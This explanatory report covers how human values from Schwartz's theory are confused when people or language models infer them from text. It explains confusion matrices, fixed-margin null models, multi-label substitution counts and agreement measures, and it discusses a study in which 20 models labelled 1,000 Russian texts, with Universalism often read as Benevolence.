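# Which human values get confused when values are inferred from text

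## Human values, their categories, and what counts as a confusion

In psychology, a human value is a broad goal that a person treats as important across many situations, such as safety, success or the welfare of other people. Psychologists usually measure values with questionnaires. More recently, researchers have also tried to infer them from texts by asking human readers or large language models (the systems behind chatbots) which value an argument, a news sentence or a social media post expresses. The answers often disagree. Some values are repeatedly mistaken for others, and in some of these pairs, one value is mistaken for the other more often than the reverse.

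Confusing one value with another can change what a text seems to be about. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that labels concern for everyone as kindness to people nearby, which reduces a demand for equal access to a story about charitable care. Anyone who uses the model's labels to profile users or analyse policy repeats the mistake.

### What it means for a text to express a value

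Most of this research uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) repeats his definition of these values as "trans-situational goals, varying in importance, that serve as guiding principles" for a person or group. *Understanding values* (Schwartz, 2022) uses "trans-situational" to separate values from norms and attitudes, which usually concern a specific action, object or situation. For example, the rule that one should return library books is a norm, and dislike of a particular tax is an attitude. Either may have a value behind it, and often several, since on Schwartz's account almost any attitude or action has implications for more than one. People rank their values, and the trade-off among the relevant ones guides what they do.

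A text has no goals, so "expressing" a value needs its own definition. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, use the term for the extent to which a post expresses attributes associated with a value. This is a little circular, but in practice a reader looks for something in the text that fits the value's definition, such as a reason, an aim, or an outcome that the writer praises or regrets.

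Four questions are easy to run together here. Take the sentence "Burglars emptied three flats on our street last night."

- Which value is it about? Security, and more exactly the safety of someone's immediate surroundings.
- Does the event support the value or violate it? It violates it. Touché's *Human Value Detection 2024*, a competition for systems that find values in texts, makes this a separate step: a system first detects that a sentence refers to a value, then decides whether what the sentence describes "attains" or "constrains" it. A burglary still counts as a reference to Security.
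- Does the author hold the value? Nobody can tell from this sentence. A reporter may have written it because it was Tuesday and the page was empty.
- Does the reader hold it? That is a fact about the reader, and in principle it has no bearing on what the sentence is about.

Value questionnaires separate the value a text expresses from the values its reader holds. In the questionnaire by Schwartz and colleagues, each item is a short portrait of a person whose wishes point to one value, and respondents say how similar that person is to themselves. The portrait's value is the same for every respondent. In ordinary reading, the text's value and the reader's values are harder to separate. Epstein and colleagues found that for eight of nineteen values, including Achievement and both kinds of Security, how strongly people held the value predicted how likely they were to see it in a post. They suggest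 that people may project their own values onto what they read.

In this report, a confusion is a wrong answer to the question of which value a text is about. Chetvergov and colleagues likewise require a language model to name the value in a situation, regardless of the model's own preferences or whether the situation is morally acceptable.

### Ten values on a circle, and nineteen

Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* lists ten values and describes each by its central goal. The table follows their order around a circle, so the last value, Universalism, is next to the first, Self-Direction. The third column shows what each value became in the 2012 version.

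| Value | Central goal | In the nineteen-value version | Higher-order group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-Direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action | Openness to Change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | One value | Openness to Change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | One value | Openness to Change or Self-Enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | One value | Self-Enhancement |
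| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Dominance; resources; Face (new) | Self-Enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability of self, relationships and society | Personal; societal | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of acts that would upset others or break norms | Rules; interpersonal | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Tradition; Humility (new) | Conservation |
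| Benevolence | Welfare of people one is often in contact with | Caring; dependability | Self-Transcendence |
| Universalism | Understanding, tolerance and protection of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance | Self-Transcendence |

Neighbouring values on the circle have compatible motives, and values on opposite sides conflict. For example, seeking success for oneself is compatible with seeking authority over others but tends to get in the way of helping them. Among the four groups, Openness to Change opposes Conservation, and Self-Enhancement opposes Self-Transcendence. Tradition and Conformity share a wedge of the circle because they share a broad goal. Tradition sits on the outside because it conflicts more strongly with the values opposite.

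Neighbouring values often differ in a single detail, which a short text can easily leave out. Schwartz says that Conformity and Tradition both subordinate the self to outside expectations. Conformity means deferring to people one deals with, such as parents, teachers or bosses, while Tradition means deferring to customs and ideas handed down from the past. Power and Achievement both concern social esteem, but in Achievement the esteem comes from performing well, and in Power it comes from holding a dominant position. Schwartz and colleagues find that the concern for society in Universalism differs from Benevolence only in whether it extends to all members of society or to one's own group.

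Schwartz's theory gives reason to expect confusion between neighbouring values. He has described the circle of values from the start as a continuum, like the colour circle, and in 1992 he called his own division of it arbitrary. The boundaries between the ten values are fuzzy, so neighbouring values overlap in survey data.

The nineteen-value version divides the same circle more finely, mostly by splitting values whose definitions had several parts. These splits can matter. In a study of attitudes to immigration in Italy, Spain and Germany, which Schwartz and colleagues cite, concern for the stability of society strongly predicted the belief that immigration does harm, but concern for personal safety did not predict it at all. Humility and Face did not come simply from splitting a definition. Humility collects questionnaire items about modesty and contentment that had counted towards Tradition,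 although Tradition's definition never mentioned them. Face, the wish to protect one's public image, combines elements of Power and Security and lies on the border between them. Schwartz and colleagues tested the scheme on 6,059 people in ten countries and found broad support for it. *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (2022) reports that a revised questionnaire later reproduced the predicted order of all nineteen values.

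What counts as an error depends partly on which version of the list is used. Mistaking a sentence about personal safety for one about the safety of society is an error on the list of nineteen values but not on the list of ten.

Hedonism raises a similar problem at the level of value groups. It shares elements of Openness to Change and Self-Enhancement, and in about two thirds of earlier samples it lay closer to Openness. Chetvergov and colleagues place it in Openness and call this an explicit reporting convention. *Exploring shifts in values among urban Senegalese* does the same, while noting that the theory puts Hedonism between the two groups. Under this convention, mistaking Stimulation for Hedonism is an error within one group. If Hedonism is placed in Self-Enhancement instead, the same mistake becomes an error between groups. Any figure for how many errors cross between groups therefore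 depends on where Hedonism is placed.

### One text, three sources of confusion

Consider an invented text: "When the river rose, the village opened its school hall and gave a bed to everyone who knocked."

One reader labels this Universalism because the offer went to everyone, while another labels it Benevolence because a village was looking after its own people. If a study treats Universalism as the correct answer, called the reference label, the second reader's label is a confusion, written Universalism→Benevolence. Three quite different things could have happened here, but a count of confusions doesn't distinguish between them.

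The reader may have misread the text. Suppose it went on, "Most of them were lorry drivers whom nobody there had met." The guidance in Touché's 2024 task assigns Benevolence when the value refers to family and friends, and Universalism when it refers to people in general. The drivers were strangers, so Universalism applies. A reader who still answers Benevolence, perhaps because beds and kindness suggest it, has missed a fact in the text that a more careful reader would notice.

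The text may instead express both values. For example, it might continue, "The mayor had promised her neighbours that none of them would ever sleep outside, and she thought every person on earth deserved the same." The text now expresses concern for both her neighbours and humanity. Someone who answers Benevolence has understood it but could give only one answer.

The definitions may also overlap. If everyone who knocked in the original sentence lived in the village, which has six hundred inhabitants, then there is a single concern, for the villagers, and no fact is missing. But a village fits both definitions in the 2024 guidance, which assigns Benevolence to "a delineated in-group within a person's immediate environment" and Universalism to "any social group or people in general". Schwartz's older wording, about people with whom one is in frequent personal contact, covers only some of the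 villagers. Two experts could agree on everything that happened that night and still choose different labels, and only a change to the definitions would settle the disagreement.

These sources should respond to different remedies. Using better readers should remove misreadings, and allowing two labels per text should remove most of the errors on texts with two values. Confusions caused by overlapping definitions should remain after both changes but shift when the definitions are rewritten. Few studies vary all three, though, and some designs make the sources hard to separate. Chetvergov and colleagues gave their models the names of the ten values without definitions, while their human annotators had a guide with definitions and examples. A model that answers Benevolence there may have misread the text, or it may have read the text well but understood the word more broadly than the guide defines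 it.

### Tasks, reference labels and scores

In a single-choice task, each text gets exactly one value, as in the study by Chetvergov and colleagues, where the reader's main answer must be one of Schwartz's ten. In a multi-label task, each value is a separate yes-or-no question, so a text can have several values or none. Touché's *Human Value Detection 2023* works this way with twenty categories, the nineteen plus one for objectivity. One of its examples argues against banning school prayer because a student who wants to pray should be able to if it does not interfere with classes. Its four labels are both kinds of Self-Direction, Tradition, and Universalism: concern. Self-Direction and Tradition belong to opposed groups on the circle. If the task had allowed only one label, a reader could sensibly have picked Tradition where the reference had Self-Direction, and would seem to have confused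 two opposed values. Tasks can also be graded. Epstein and colleagues had people rate from 0 to 6 how strongly each value comes through in a post.

Experts can assign reference labels from a coding manual, researchers can take the majority or average of a crowd's judgements, or language models can propose labels for people to check. Chetvergov and colleagues kept only texts on which two models had agreed, then had two people label each one independently. None of these methods can directly establish the true value of a text. If the models that propose the labels share a bias, the labels may reflect it, and a reader without that bias will seem to be wrong. Epstein and colleagues argue that some posts have no single correct answer, because two people can read the same post in different but valid ways. On that view, some of what a study counts as confusion is ordinary disagreement among readers.

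Studies then score readers against the reference labels, value by value. Recall is the share of texts with a given reference value that the reader labels with it. Precision is the share of texts the reader labels with a value that have it in the reference. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. For Universalism, Chetvergov and colleagues report a precision of 0.833 and a recall of 0.475 over twenty language models, which gives an F1 of about 0.6. When these models answer Universalism, they are usually right, but they miss more than half of the texts that have it.

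Researchers often summarize a system's performance with macro-F1, the plain average of F1 over all values, which gives rare and common values equal weight. Not all published averages are calculated this way. The best run in Touché's 2024 results has an overall F1 of 0.39, while the plain mean of its nineteen per-value scores is about 0.36. Averaging precision and recall across values before combining them into F1 would produce a gap in that direction. The difference is small but large enough to reorder systems with close scores.

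These scores don't show which values the missed texts were assigned to instead. With a recall of 0.475 for Universalism, the errors could be scattered over the nine other values, or nearly all of them could fall on Benevolence. Distinguishing these cases requires counting errors by pair and by direction. Chetvergov and colleagues do this, and they interpret errors that run both ways between two values as a sign of an ambiguous boundary, and errors that run one way as a sign that one category is collapsing into the other. The interpretation is plausible, but a reader who overuses the label "Benevolence" would also produce one-way errors, even without any particular difficulty recognizing Universalism. So when a study reports that one value is regularly labeled as another, its readers may have misread the texts, the texts may have expressed both values, or the two definitions may overlap.

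## How confusions between values are counted

Researchers use a confusion matrix to see which labels the missed texts received instead. Each row contains the texts with a particular reference label, and each column contains the texts that the reader gave a particular label. The matrix below is an invented example with 100 texts for each of three values.

| Reference label | Predicted Universalism | Predicted Benevolence | Predicted Security | Recall |
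| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Universalism | 60 | 30 | 10 | 0.60 |
| Benevolence | 4 | 90 | 6 | 0.90 |
| Security | 6 | 14 | 80 | 0.80 |
| Precision | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.83 | |

Correct answers lie on the diagonal. Recall is calculated from a row. The reader recognized 60 of the 100 Universalism texts, so recall for Universalism is 0.60. To calculate precision, we use a column. The reader answered Universalism 70 times (60 + 4 + 6) and was right 60 times, so precision is 60/70, or 0.86. Precision for Benevolence is lower, at 90/134, or 0.67, because the reader gave that answer 134 times and was right only 90 times. Only 100 texts had Benevolence as their reference label.

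The reader missed 40 Universalism texts and labeled 30 of them as Benevolence, but it labeled only 4 Benevolence texts as Universalism. It may be mistaking concern for everyone for kindness to people nearby, but these counts alone don't establish that.

Unequal numbers of texts per value can distort such comparisons. Suppose the set had 1,000 Security texts and the reader misread them at the same rates as before, so that the Security row became 60, 140, 800. Precision for Universalism would fall from 0.86 to 0.48 because its column would now include 60 Security texts. Recall would not change. With such a dataset, it is therefore safer to compare the two directions as shares of their rows (here 30% and 4%) than as raw counts.

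The direction of a confusion also depends on whose labels the study treats as correct. *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) describes the confusion matrix as a cross table of two raters, one of which is the true classification. If both raters are ordinary readers with equal authority, swapping them turns every A→B confusion into B→A.

### Could a preference for one label explain the gap?

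The reader in the example favors the label Benevolence. Of the 70 wrong answers, 44 are Benevolence, 16 are Security and 10 are Universalism. This preference alone might account for many of the 30 Universalism→Benevolence errors.

Chetvergov and colleagues compare the confusions they observe with a null model, which is the pattern of errors that chance would produce within stated limits. They take a language model's wrong answers and reshuffle them among the texts it got wrong. The reshuffling preserves the number of errors for each reference value and the number of times each label appears as a wrong answer. These are the row and column totals, or margins, of the confusion table, so this is a fixed-margin null model. They draw 10,000 reshuffles and check how often a pair of values is confused at least as many times as they observed.

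In the invented matrix, the 44 wrong Benevolence labels must fall on Security or Universalism texts. The Security texts have only 20 errors, so at least 24 of these labels must fall on Universalism texts, however the errors are shuffled. Benevolence texts have only 10 errors in total, so the margins alone guarantee that Universalism is mistaken for Benevolence more often than the reverse.

Write x for the number of Universalism→Benevolence errors. The fixed totals then determine every other cell:

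- Universalism→Security = 40 − x
- Security→Benevolence = 44 − x
- Benevolence→Universalism = 34 − x
- Security→Universalism = x − 24
- Benevolence→Security = x − 24

No cell can be negative, so x runs from 24 to 34. Some values of x can come about in many more ways than others. The number of ways to hand out the 70 labels is proportional to

1 / [x! × (40 − x)! × (44 − x)! × (34 − x)! × ((x − 24)!)²]

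Weighting each possible x by this quantity gives an average of 29.1, and the reverse confusion averages 34 − 29.1 = 4.9.

| Confusion | Observed | Expected from the margins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Universalism→Benevolence | 30 | 29.1 |
| Benevolence→Universalism | 4 | 4.9 |
| Universalism→Security | 10 | 10.9 |
| Security→Universalism | 6 | 5.1 |
| Benevolence→Security | 6 | 5.1 |
| Security→Benevolence | 14 | 14.9 |

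Thirty or more Universalism→Benevolence errors turn up in 37% of reshuffles. The striking 30 against 4 is about what the margins would produce anyway. (The familiar shortcut of multiplying the row total by the column total and dividing by the grand total gives 40 × 44 / 70 = 25.1. That is too low, because it places about six of the wrong Benevolence labels on Benevolence texts.)

The same 30 against 4 can be different evidence about this pair when other cells in the table change. Suppose the Security row were 18, 2, 80 instead of 6, 14, 80, and the first two rows stayed the same. The reader would then rarely answer Benevolence for a Security text, so there would be much less sign that the reader favors that label in general. The expected Universalism→Benevolence count would drop to 25.9, and a count of 30 or more would occur in only about 3 in 10,000 reshuffles.

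The null model takes the column totals as given, but 30 of the 44 wrong Benevolence labels came from the confusion being tested. A reader who couldn't tell the two values apart would also raise the Benevolence total, and the model would count part of that increase as label preference. The first matrix therefore shows that label preference is enough to explain the gap, but doesn't establish that it is the actual cause. The problem should be smaller with ten values, because nine rows then contribute errors to each column.

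In *On the Normalization of Confusion Matrices*, Erbani, Portier and colleagues (2025) separate the same factors in another way. They argue that each cell mixes the similarity of two classes with imbalances in the test set and in the predictions. Dividing each row by its total corrects for the test set, and dividing each column by its total corrects for over-used labels, but each correction disturbs the other. They therefore alternate between the two until every row and column sums to 1. On the invented matrix, this turns 30 and 4 into about 0.13 and 0.11, removing nearly all of the asymmetry. Because the procedure uses the correct answers as well as the errors, its agreement with the reshuffling is somewhat reassuring. However, their experiments used image collections such as handwritten digits, and how well the method isolates similarity between values is an open question.

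### Testing ninety pairs at once

Ten values give 10 × 9 = 90 directed pairs. If errors fell at random and a researcher tested each pair at the usual 5% level, four or five pairs would look significant on average. Chetvergov and colleagues use Holm's correction, which limits the chance of any false alarm across all the tests to 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/90, or about 0.00056, the second with 0.05/89, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

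The number of reshuffles therefore matters. With 1,000, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001, so no pair could pass. With 10,000, it is about 0.0001. This is only just below the first threshold for the nineteen-value list, which is about 0.00015 because the list has 342 directed pairs.

Holm's correction does not help when the errors are correlated. If twenty language models all misread one badly written text, the pooled count rises by twenty. Chetvergov and colleagues also check whether a confusion exceeds its expected count consistently across models, and repeat the check after removing each family of related models. This guards against distortion by a few peculiar models, but less so by a few peculiar texts, since every model read the same texts.

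### When a text can have several values

Multi-label data have no natural confusion matrix, because nothing in the labels links a missed value to an added one. Suppose a sentence has the reference labels Security and Tradition, and a system predicts Security, Conformity and Power. The system missed Tradition and wrongly added Conformity and Power. The labels don't show whether it mistook Tradition for Conformity or overlooked Tradition and found Conformity in a different phrase.

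A confusion matrix could give every combination of labels its own row and column. *Open Evaluation Tool for Layout Analysis of Document Images* (2017), which concerns software for scanned historical documents, gives the size of such a matrix as 2^(2n) cells for n labels. For nineteen values, that is 2^38, or about 275 billion. The function *sklearn.metrics.multilabel_confusion_matrix*, from the standard programming library scikit-learn, instead returns a separate two-by-two table for each label. Those tables are enough to calculate recall and precision, but they do not show which label replaced which.

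*Human Values in a Single Sentence* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) counts substitutions instead. For each sentence, it pairs every missed value with every wrongly added one, then sums the pairs over the whole test set. The sentence above contributes two substitutions, Tradition–Conformity and Tradition–Power. This is a reasonable extension of the ordinary confusion matrix, because it gives the same off-diagonal cells when every text has one reference label and one answer.

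However, this method multiplies the number of missed values by the number of added ones. A sentence with three missed and four added values contains seven errors but yields twelve substitutions, most of which can't be real. A sentence with a missed value and no added one yields none. A system that assigns many labels will therefore seem to confuse many values, while one that assigns few can miss many values and seem to confuse almost none. The number of labels a system assigns depends partly on its settings. Yeste and Rosso's best system assigns a value when its estimated probability passes 0.29, rather than the conventional 0.5, and changing this threshold changes the substitutions even though the system's estimates stay the same.

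Common values also dominate the raw counts, because a value that appears in many sentences can be missed many times, and a system that has learned to predict it will often add it where it doesn't belong. Yeste and Rosso correct for this by dividing each pair's count by the two values' total involvement in errors, which measures how much of the error involving these values occurs between them. In their data, this correction raises the association between confusion and closeness on the circle from negligible to modest and statistically significant.

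The correction probably removes only part of the effect of prevalence. The invented matrix with 1,000 Security texts has 146 errors between Security and Benevolence, counting both directions, and 34 between Universalism and Benevolence, a ratio of 4.3. With 100 texts per value, the counts were 20 and 34, a ratio of 0.6. Dividing by the sum of the two values' error totals lowers the 4.3 to 3.1, and dividing by their product lowers it to about 2.1. Either way, Security and Benevolence still look like the more confusable pair, only because the set has more Security texts. A matrix with three values is an extreme case, because a single common value affects every other value's total.

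Yeste and Rosso also add together the errors in both directions between two values. This does little harm for their purpose, since the distance from Universalism to Benevolence on the circle is the same as the distance back. But 30 errors one way and 4 the other give the same total, 34, as 17 each way. Multi-label data doesn't require combining them, because each substitution has a direction, from the missed value to the added one. That direction is less trustworthy than in a single-choice task, though, since missing one value and adding another may have nothing to do with each other.

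In *MLCM*, Heydarian, Doyle and Samavi (2022) build a multi-label confusion matrix that keeps the two directions of confusion separate. It has an extra column for reference labels that the system failed to predict and an extra row for items that have no true label. For nineteen values, the table has twenty rows and twenty columns, which a person can still read. The extra column matters most for values because it records omissions that substitution counts drop, such as when a system that predicts few labels misses Humility. The extra row records values that a system predicts for a sentence where the annotators found none.

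Heydarian and colleagues demonstrate their matrix on heart recordings with nine classes and film posters with eighteen. Krstinić, Braović and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-label Classifier Performance Evaluation with Confusion Matrix*, had already proposed a different way to build one, and Erbani, Portier and colleagues, in *Confusion Matrices*, later derived another from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving quantities from one arrangement to another as efficiently as possible. Any such method has to add a rule about which errors belong together, because the labels don't contain that information. Two studies that use different rules can therefore report different confusions from the same answers.

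### Near misses

So far every error has counted the same. But if the correct value is Universalism, a reader who hesitates between Universalism and Benevolence and then picks Benevolence has arguably done better than one who never considered Universalism.

Chetvergov and colleagues capture this by asking each model for its three best answers in order. Accuracy at three (Acc@3) is the share of texts whose reference label is among those three answers. Top-3 rescue is the share of texts with a wrong first answer whose reference label came second or third. Some rescues happen by chance. With ten values, a model that picked its second and third answers at random would rescue 2/9 of its errors, or 22%. Even a rate far above 22% could reflect either uncertainty about the boundary between two values or texts that express both, and the measure does not distinguish between these explanations.

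Where two readers each rank all the values, rank-biased overlap compares the complete lists and gives more weight to the top. At each depth d, it takes the share A of the top d values that the lists have in common, then averages these shares with weights that shrink by a factor p at each step:

RBO = (1 − p) × (A₁ + p × A₂ + p² × A₃ + …)

With p = 0.5, two lists that differ only in the order of their first two values score 0.5, while two that differ only in the order of the second and third score 0.875. The measure suits readers who give graded ratings, since ratings can be turned into rankings, but it is of little use when the reference is a single label. The score is the same whichever list is the reference, so it doesn't show which value was mistaken for which.

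Errors can also be graded by how far apart the two values are on the value circle. Universalism and Benevolence are one step apart, and the greatest distance between any two of the ten values is five steps. Yeste and Rosso suggest that scores weighted by distance may reflect the seriousness of mistakes better than macro-F1 does. Mistaking Stimulation for Tradition, for example, does seem worse than mistaking it for Hedonism.

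Counting steps, however, assumes that the values are evenly spaced. Tradition and Conformity share a wedge of the circle, so Conformity could count as one step from Benevolence or as two. A more serious objection is that a distance-weighted score would treat every one-step error as among the mildest possible, including one that turns a demand for equal access into a story about charity. Whether confusing two neighbouring values matters depends on what the labels are for.

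### Why agreement scores do not show which values are confused

Studies of values in text nearly always report how well readers agree, usually as Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. Both correct for the agreement that chance would produce. Cohen's kappa compares two readers:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two readers would agree if each used every label as often as before but assigned the labels without regard to the text. In the invented matrix, the reader and the reference agree on 230 of 300 texts, or 0.767. Each value has a third of the reference labels, so the expected agreement is one third, however often the reader uses each label. Kappa is then (0.767 − 0.333) / 0.667 = 0.65.

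Spreading the errors evenly within each row changes the rows to 60, 20, 20; 5, 90, 5; and 10, 10, 80. This removes the preference for Benevolence and the gap between 30 and 4, but kappa is still 0.65. When a dataset has the same number of texts for each value, kappa against the reference labels is just accuracy rescaled. In the study by Chetvergov and colleagues, annotators matched the reference labels in 78.1% of judgements, with a kappa of 0.756, and (0.781 − 0.1) / 0.9 gives the same figure up to rounding.

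In multi-label data, studies can calculate kappa separately for each value, treating its presence in each text as a yes-or-no decision. For rare values, kappa can be low even when coders agree on almost every sentence. Suppose two coders check 1,000 sentences for Humility, both find it in the same 2, and each finds it in 4 others where the other coder does not. They agree on 99.2% of sentences, almost always that Humility is absent, but kappa is only 0.33. The low kappa reflects how rarely the coders agree on where Humility occurs, but it doesn't show whether, when only one coder found Humility, the other found Tradition, Conformity or no value at all.

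Krippendorff's alpha works with disagreement instead:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Krippendorff's alpha can handle any number of readers and gaps in the data, so it is convenient when each member of a crowd rates only some of the texts. It also lets the researcher decide how much each disagreement counts. For ratings from 0 to 6, the usual choice is the squared difference, so 0 against 6 counts 36 times as much as 5 against 6. Disagreements between value labels could be weighted in the same way by their distance on the value circle. If all disagreements between labels count equally, alpha for the invented matrix is also about 0.65.

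Two language models can agree closely even when both often confuse one value with another. If both tend to label Universalism texts as Benevolence, they will agree on those texts, which will raise the kappa between them. Low agreement could come from two readers who draw one boundary between values differently and agree on everything else, or from readers who label half the texts carelessly. Telling these cases apart requires the full table of answers, which counts Universalism texts labelled as Benevolence separately from Benevolence texts labelled as Universalism.

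## Language models choosing one value for each of 1,000 Russian texts

Chetvergov and colleagues compiled a full table of such confusions in July 2026. They gave 21 language models 1,000 short Russian texts, each describing a situation, and asked which of Schwartz's ten values each text expresses. A few pairs of values make up much of the wrong answers, and in several of these pairs, nearly all the errors mistake the same value for the other.

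### The texts and the prompt

Chetvergov and colleagues started from 70,649 candidate texts from several sources, including the ethics examples in *TAPE* (2022), a benchmark of Russian language understanding, which supplied 88 of the final 1,000. ValueLlama, a model trained to find values in text, and GPT-4.1-mini, a small general-purpose model from OpenAI, labelled the candidates. The researchers kept a label only when the two models agreed, and they selected 100 texts for each value. Two people then labelled every text independently.

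With equal numbers, one-way errors can't come from one value simply having more texts than another.

The models all got the same Russian prompt, which listed the names of the ten values without the definitions that the people had. Each model had to rank its three best answers. Phi-3-Medium gave a usable answer only 57.7% of the time, so the researchers left it out of the error analysis. The other 20 models gave 20,000 first answers, or 2,000 for each value.

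### Most wrong answers are near misses

The models' first choice was correct 68.3% of the time, and the correct value was among their three choices 89.2% of the time. The models gave 6,153 wrong first answers, not counting just under 200 that were unusable.

Values next to the correct one on the circle account for 50.9% of these errors, compared with 24.4% under the null model. Directly opposite values account for 6.4%, compared with 10.8% under the null model. Each value has two neighbours among the nine alternatives, so errors spread evenly over the alternatives would land on a neighbour 22% of the time. The null model's 24.4% is barely higher, so the language models' tendency to choose particular labels explains almost none of the clustering.

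When a model's first answer was a neighbour of the correct value, its second or third answer was correct in 87.5% of cases. When the first answer was further from the correct value, this rate was about 40 percentage points lower. Chetvergov and colleagues conclude that models often find the right region of the circle but rank the neighbouring values inconsistently.

This may slightly overstate how well the models infer values from the texts. A model could pick its first answer from the text and then fill the other two places with that answer's neighbours, without using the text again. It would recover every adjacent error and no others. A high recovery rate for adjacent errors could therefore come partly from associations between value names. But such associations wouldn't explain why the models also recovered nearly half of the more distant errors, about twice what guessing would achieve.

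The values differ a lot in difficulty.

| Value | Recall | Precision | Share of all answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Universalism | 0.475 | 0.833 | 5.8% |
| Tradition | 0.605 | 0.907 | 6.7% |
| Benevolence | 0.818 | about 0.66 | about 12.5% |

(The last two figures for Benevolence follow from the published totals for its higher-order group.) Each value should receive 10% of the answers. The models chose Benevolence more than twice as often as Universalism, although the set contains the same number of texts for each.

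These differences remain in a regression that controls for the source and length of the texts. The odds that a model recognizes the value in a Universalism text are 0.40 times the odds for an Achievement text (95% interval 0.21 to 0.77), and the odds for a Benevolence text are 2.18 times those for an Achievement text (1.16 to 4.08). Both estimates are imprecise. Text length has no detectable effect on whether the models choose the right value.

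### The recurring confusions

When Chetvergov and colleagues pooled the answers of all 20 models, 16 of the 90 possible confusions occurred more often than the null model predicts. Eight of these also recurred consistently across models. The table shows five of the eight, with their rates in both directions.

| Confusion | Share of texts with the first value | Reverse direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
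| Universalism→Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Stimulation→Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Conformity→Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Hedonism→Stimulation | 14.5% | 18.2% |
| Tradition→Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |

The eight also include Security→Power, another confusion the researchers describe as strongly asymmetric, and Achievement→Self-Direction, which is unusual because the two values are three steps apart on the circle. The five confusions in the table make up about 30% of all errors.

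Universalism→Benevolence is the most frequent confusion, but Tradition→Conformity exceeds the null's prediction by the largest factor, 4.48. Security→Power is 4.28 times as frequent as predicted, and the other six, including Universalism→Benevolence, are 2.15 to 3.48 times as frequent. The ratio for Universalism→Benevolence is lower partly because this confusion is so common that it inflates the total of wrong Benevolence answers, which the null holds fixed.

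A rough check of the published figures suggests that the models have no general preference for answering Benevolence. They wrongly gave that answer about 835 times, and about 590 of those answers were for Universalism texts. Texts for the other eight values account for only about 245, which is 1.5% of the answers on those texts. A general preference would have produced more wrong Benevolence answers there too.

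The same calculation gives less support to the researchers' description of Universalism→Benevolence as a one-way collapse. The models wrongly answered Universalism only about 190 times, and 58 of those answers, or 30%, were for Benevolence texts. If the wrong answers had come equally from all nine other values, the share would have been 11%. Similarly, about 37% of the wrong Tradition answers were for Conformity texts. The models seem to confuse each pair in both directions, and also to rarely choose Universalism or Tradition for any text. The tenfold gap between 29.5% and 2.9% reflects both tendencies.

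Three of the one-way confusions form a chain, in which the models mistake Tradition for Conformity, Conformity for Security, and Security for Power. Conformity gains texts from Tradition and loses others to Security, so a value in the middle of the chain can end up with roughly the right number of texts even though many of them are the wrong ones. Conformity and Security together received about 20% of the models' answers, which is the correct share.

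### What the misread texts have in common

Chetvergov and colleagues looked more closely at 62 texts on which at least ten of the 20 models had made the same recurring error, and sorted them by what seemed to have gone wrong. The examples of each kind below are invented.

| Confusion | Texts | What went wrong | Invented example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Universalism→Benevolence | 23 | Concern for everyone becomes care between persons | "The clinic treats whoever comes in, with or without papers." |
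| Conformity→Security | 11 | The safe outcome replaces the rule | "She made her son wait at the empty crossing, because one does not walk on red." |
| Security→Power | 9 | Protective control becomes dominance | "After the thefts, the residents locked the courtyard and hired a guard." |
| Stimulation→Hedonism | 9 | Pleasure hides the novelty | "He had never been on a motorbike before, and he laughed all the way down the hill." |
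| Tradition→Conformity | 8 | An inherited custom becomes obedience | "They fast before Easter, as their grandparents did." |
| Achievement→Self-Direction | 2 | Working independently hides the aim of success | "She taught herself programming at night and won the regional contest." |

In the crossing example, the boy waits because of the rule. The road is empty, so nobody is in danger, but most people know that traffic rules exist to prevent accidents. A model that answers Security has named the rule's purpose instead of the boy's reason for waiting. The Security→Power example is similar. A locked gate and a guard are means of controlling people, which fits Power, but the residents want them for protection.

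These descriptions seem more informative for some pairs than for others. If a model answers Benevolence for a Universalism text, saying "the scope contracted" nearly restates the error, because the two values differ mainly in scope. Conformity and Security differ in several ways, so it is informative that the errors tend to replace a rule with its outcome. But the researchers identified all of these patterns after seeing the errors. A stronger test would be to rewrite the texts, for example so that the rule at the crossing has nothing to do with safety, and check whether the wrong answers disappear.

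In the audit, at least half of the models answered Benevolence for each of 23 Universalism texts. Those texts account for at least 230 of the roughly 590 errors of this kind, or 39%. Because the errors are unevenly spread, a different sample of 100 Universalism texts might have given a noticeably higher or lower error rate, even with the same models.

None of the 62 texts has Hedonism as its reference label, although the models mistook Hedonism for Stimulation 14.5% of the time. Those errors are probably spread over many texts, with different models mislabeling different ones.

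### Models differ in how they go wrong

Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a model specialized for programming, answered Benevolence for 80% of the Universalism texts. Without this outlier, the average for the remaining 19 models is still about 27%.

SOLAR-10.7B and Granite-3.3-8B confused Stimulation and Hedonism in opposite directions. SOLAR-10.7B labeled 71% of the Hedonism texts as Stimulation, while Granite-3.3-8B labeled 66% of the Stimulation texts as Hedonism. Chetvergov and colleagues call the boundary between the two values genuinely bidirectional, which is true of the pooled answers. However, pooling two models with strong, opposite tendencies produces errors in both directions even if neither model errs much in both. A single model's errors on this pair therefore can't be assumed to cancel out.

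The models differ in which values they recognize well, not just in overall quality. A statistical test clearly rejects the hypothesis that a model's overall quality and a value's overall difficulty are enough to predict how well the model recognizes that value (χ² = 3,499 with 171 degrees of freedom). For example, GLM-4.7-Flash is unusually prone to reading Achievement as Self-Direction, which it did on 41% of the Achievement texts.

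Models from the same family make only slightly more similar mistakes than models from different families, even though developers often train them on similar data. On a scale where 1 means identical error profiles, the average similarity is 0.634 within families and 0.621 between them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers removed the 11 families one at a time, six of the eight confusions remained significant every time, and the other two did in ten of the 11 cases.

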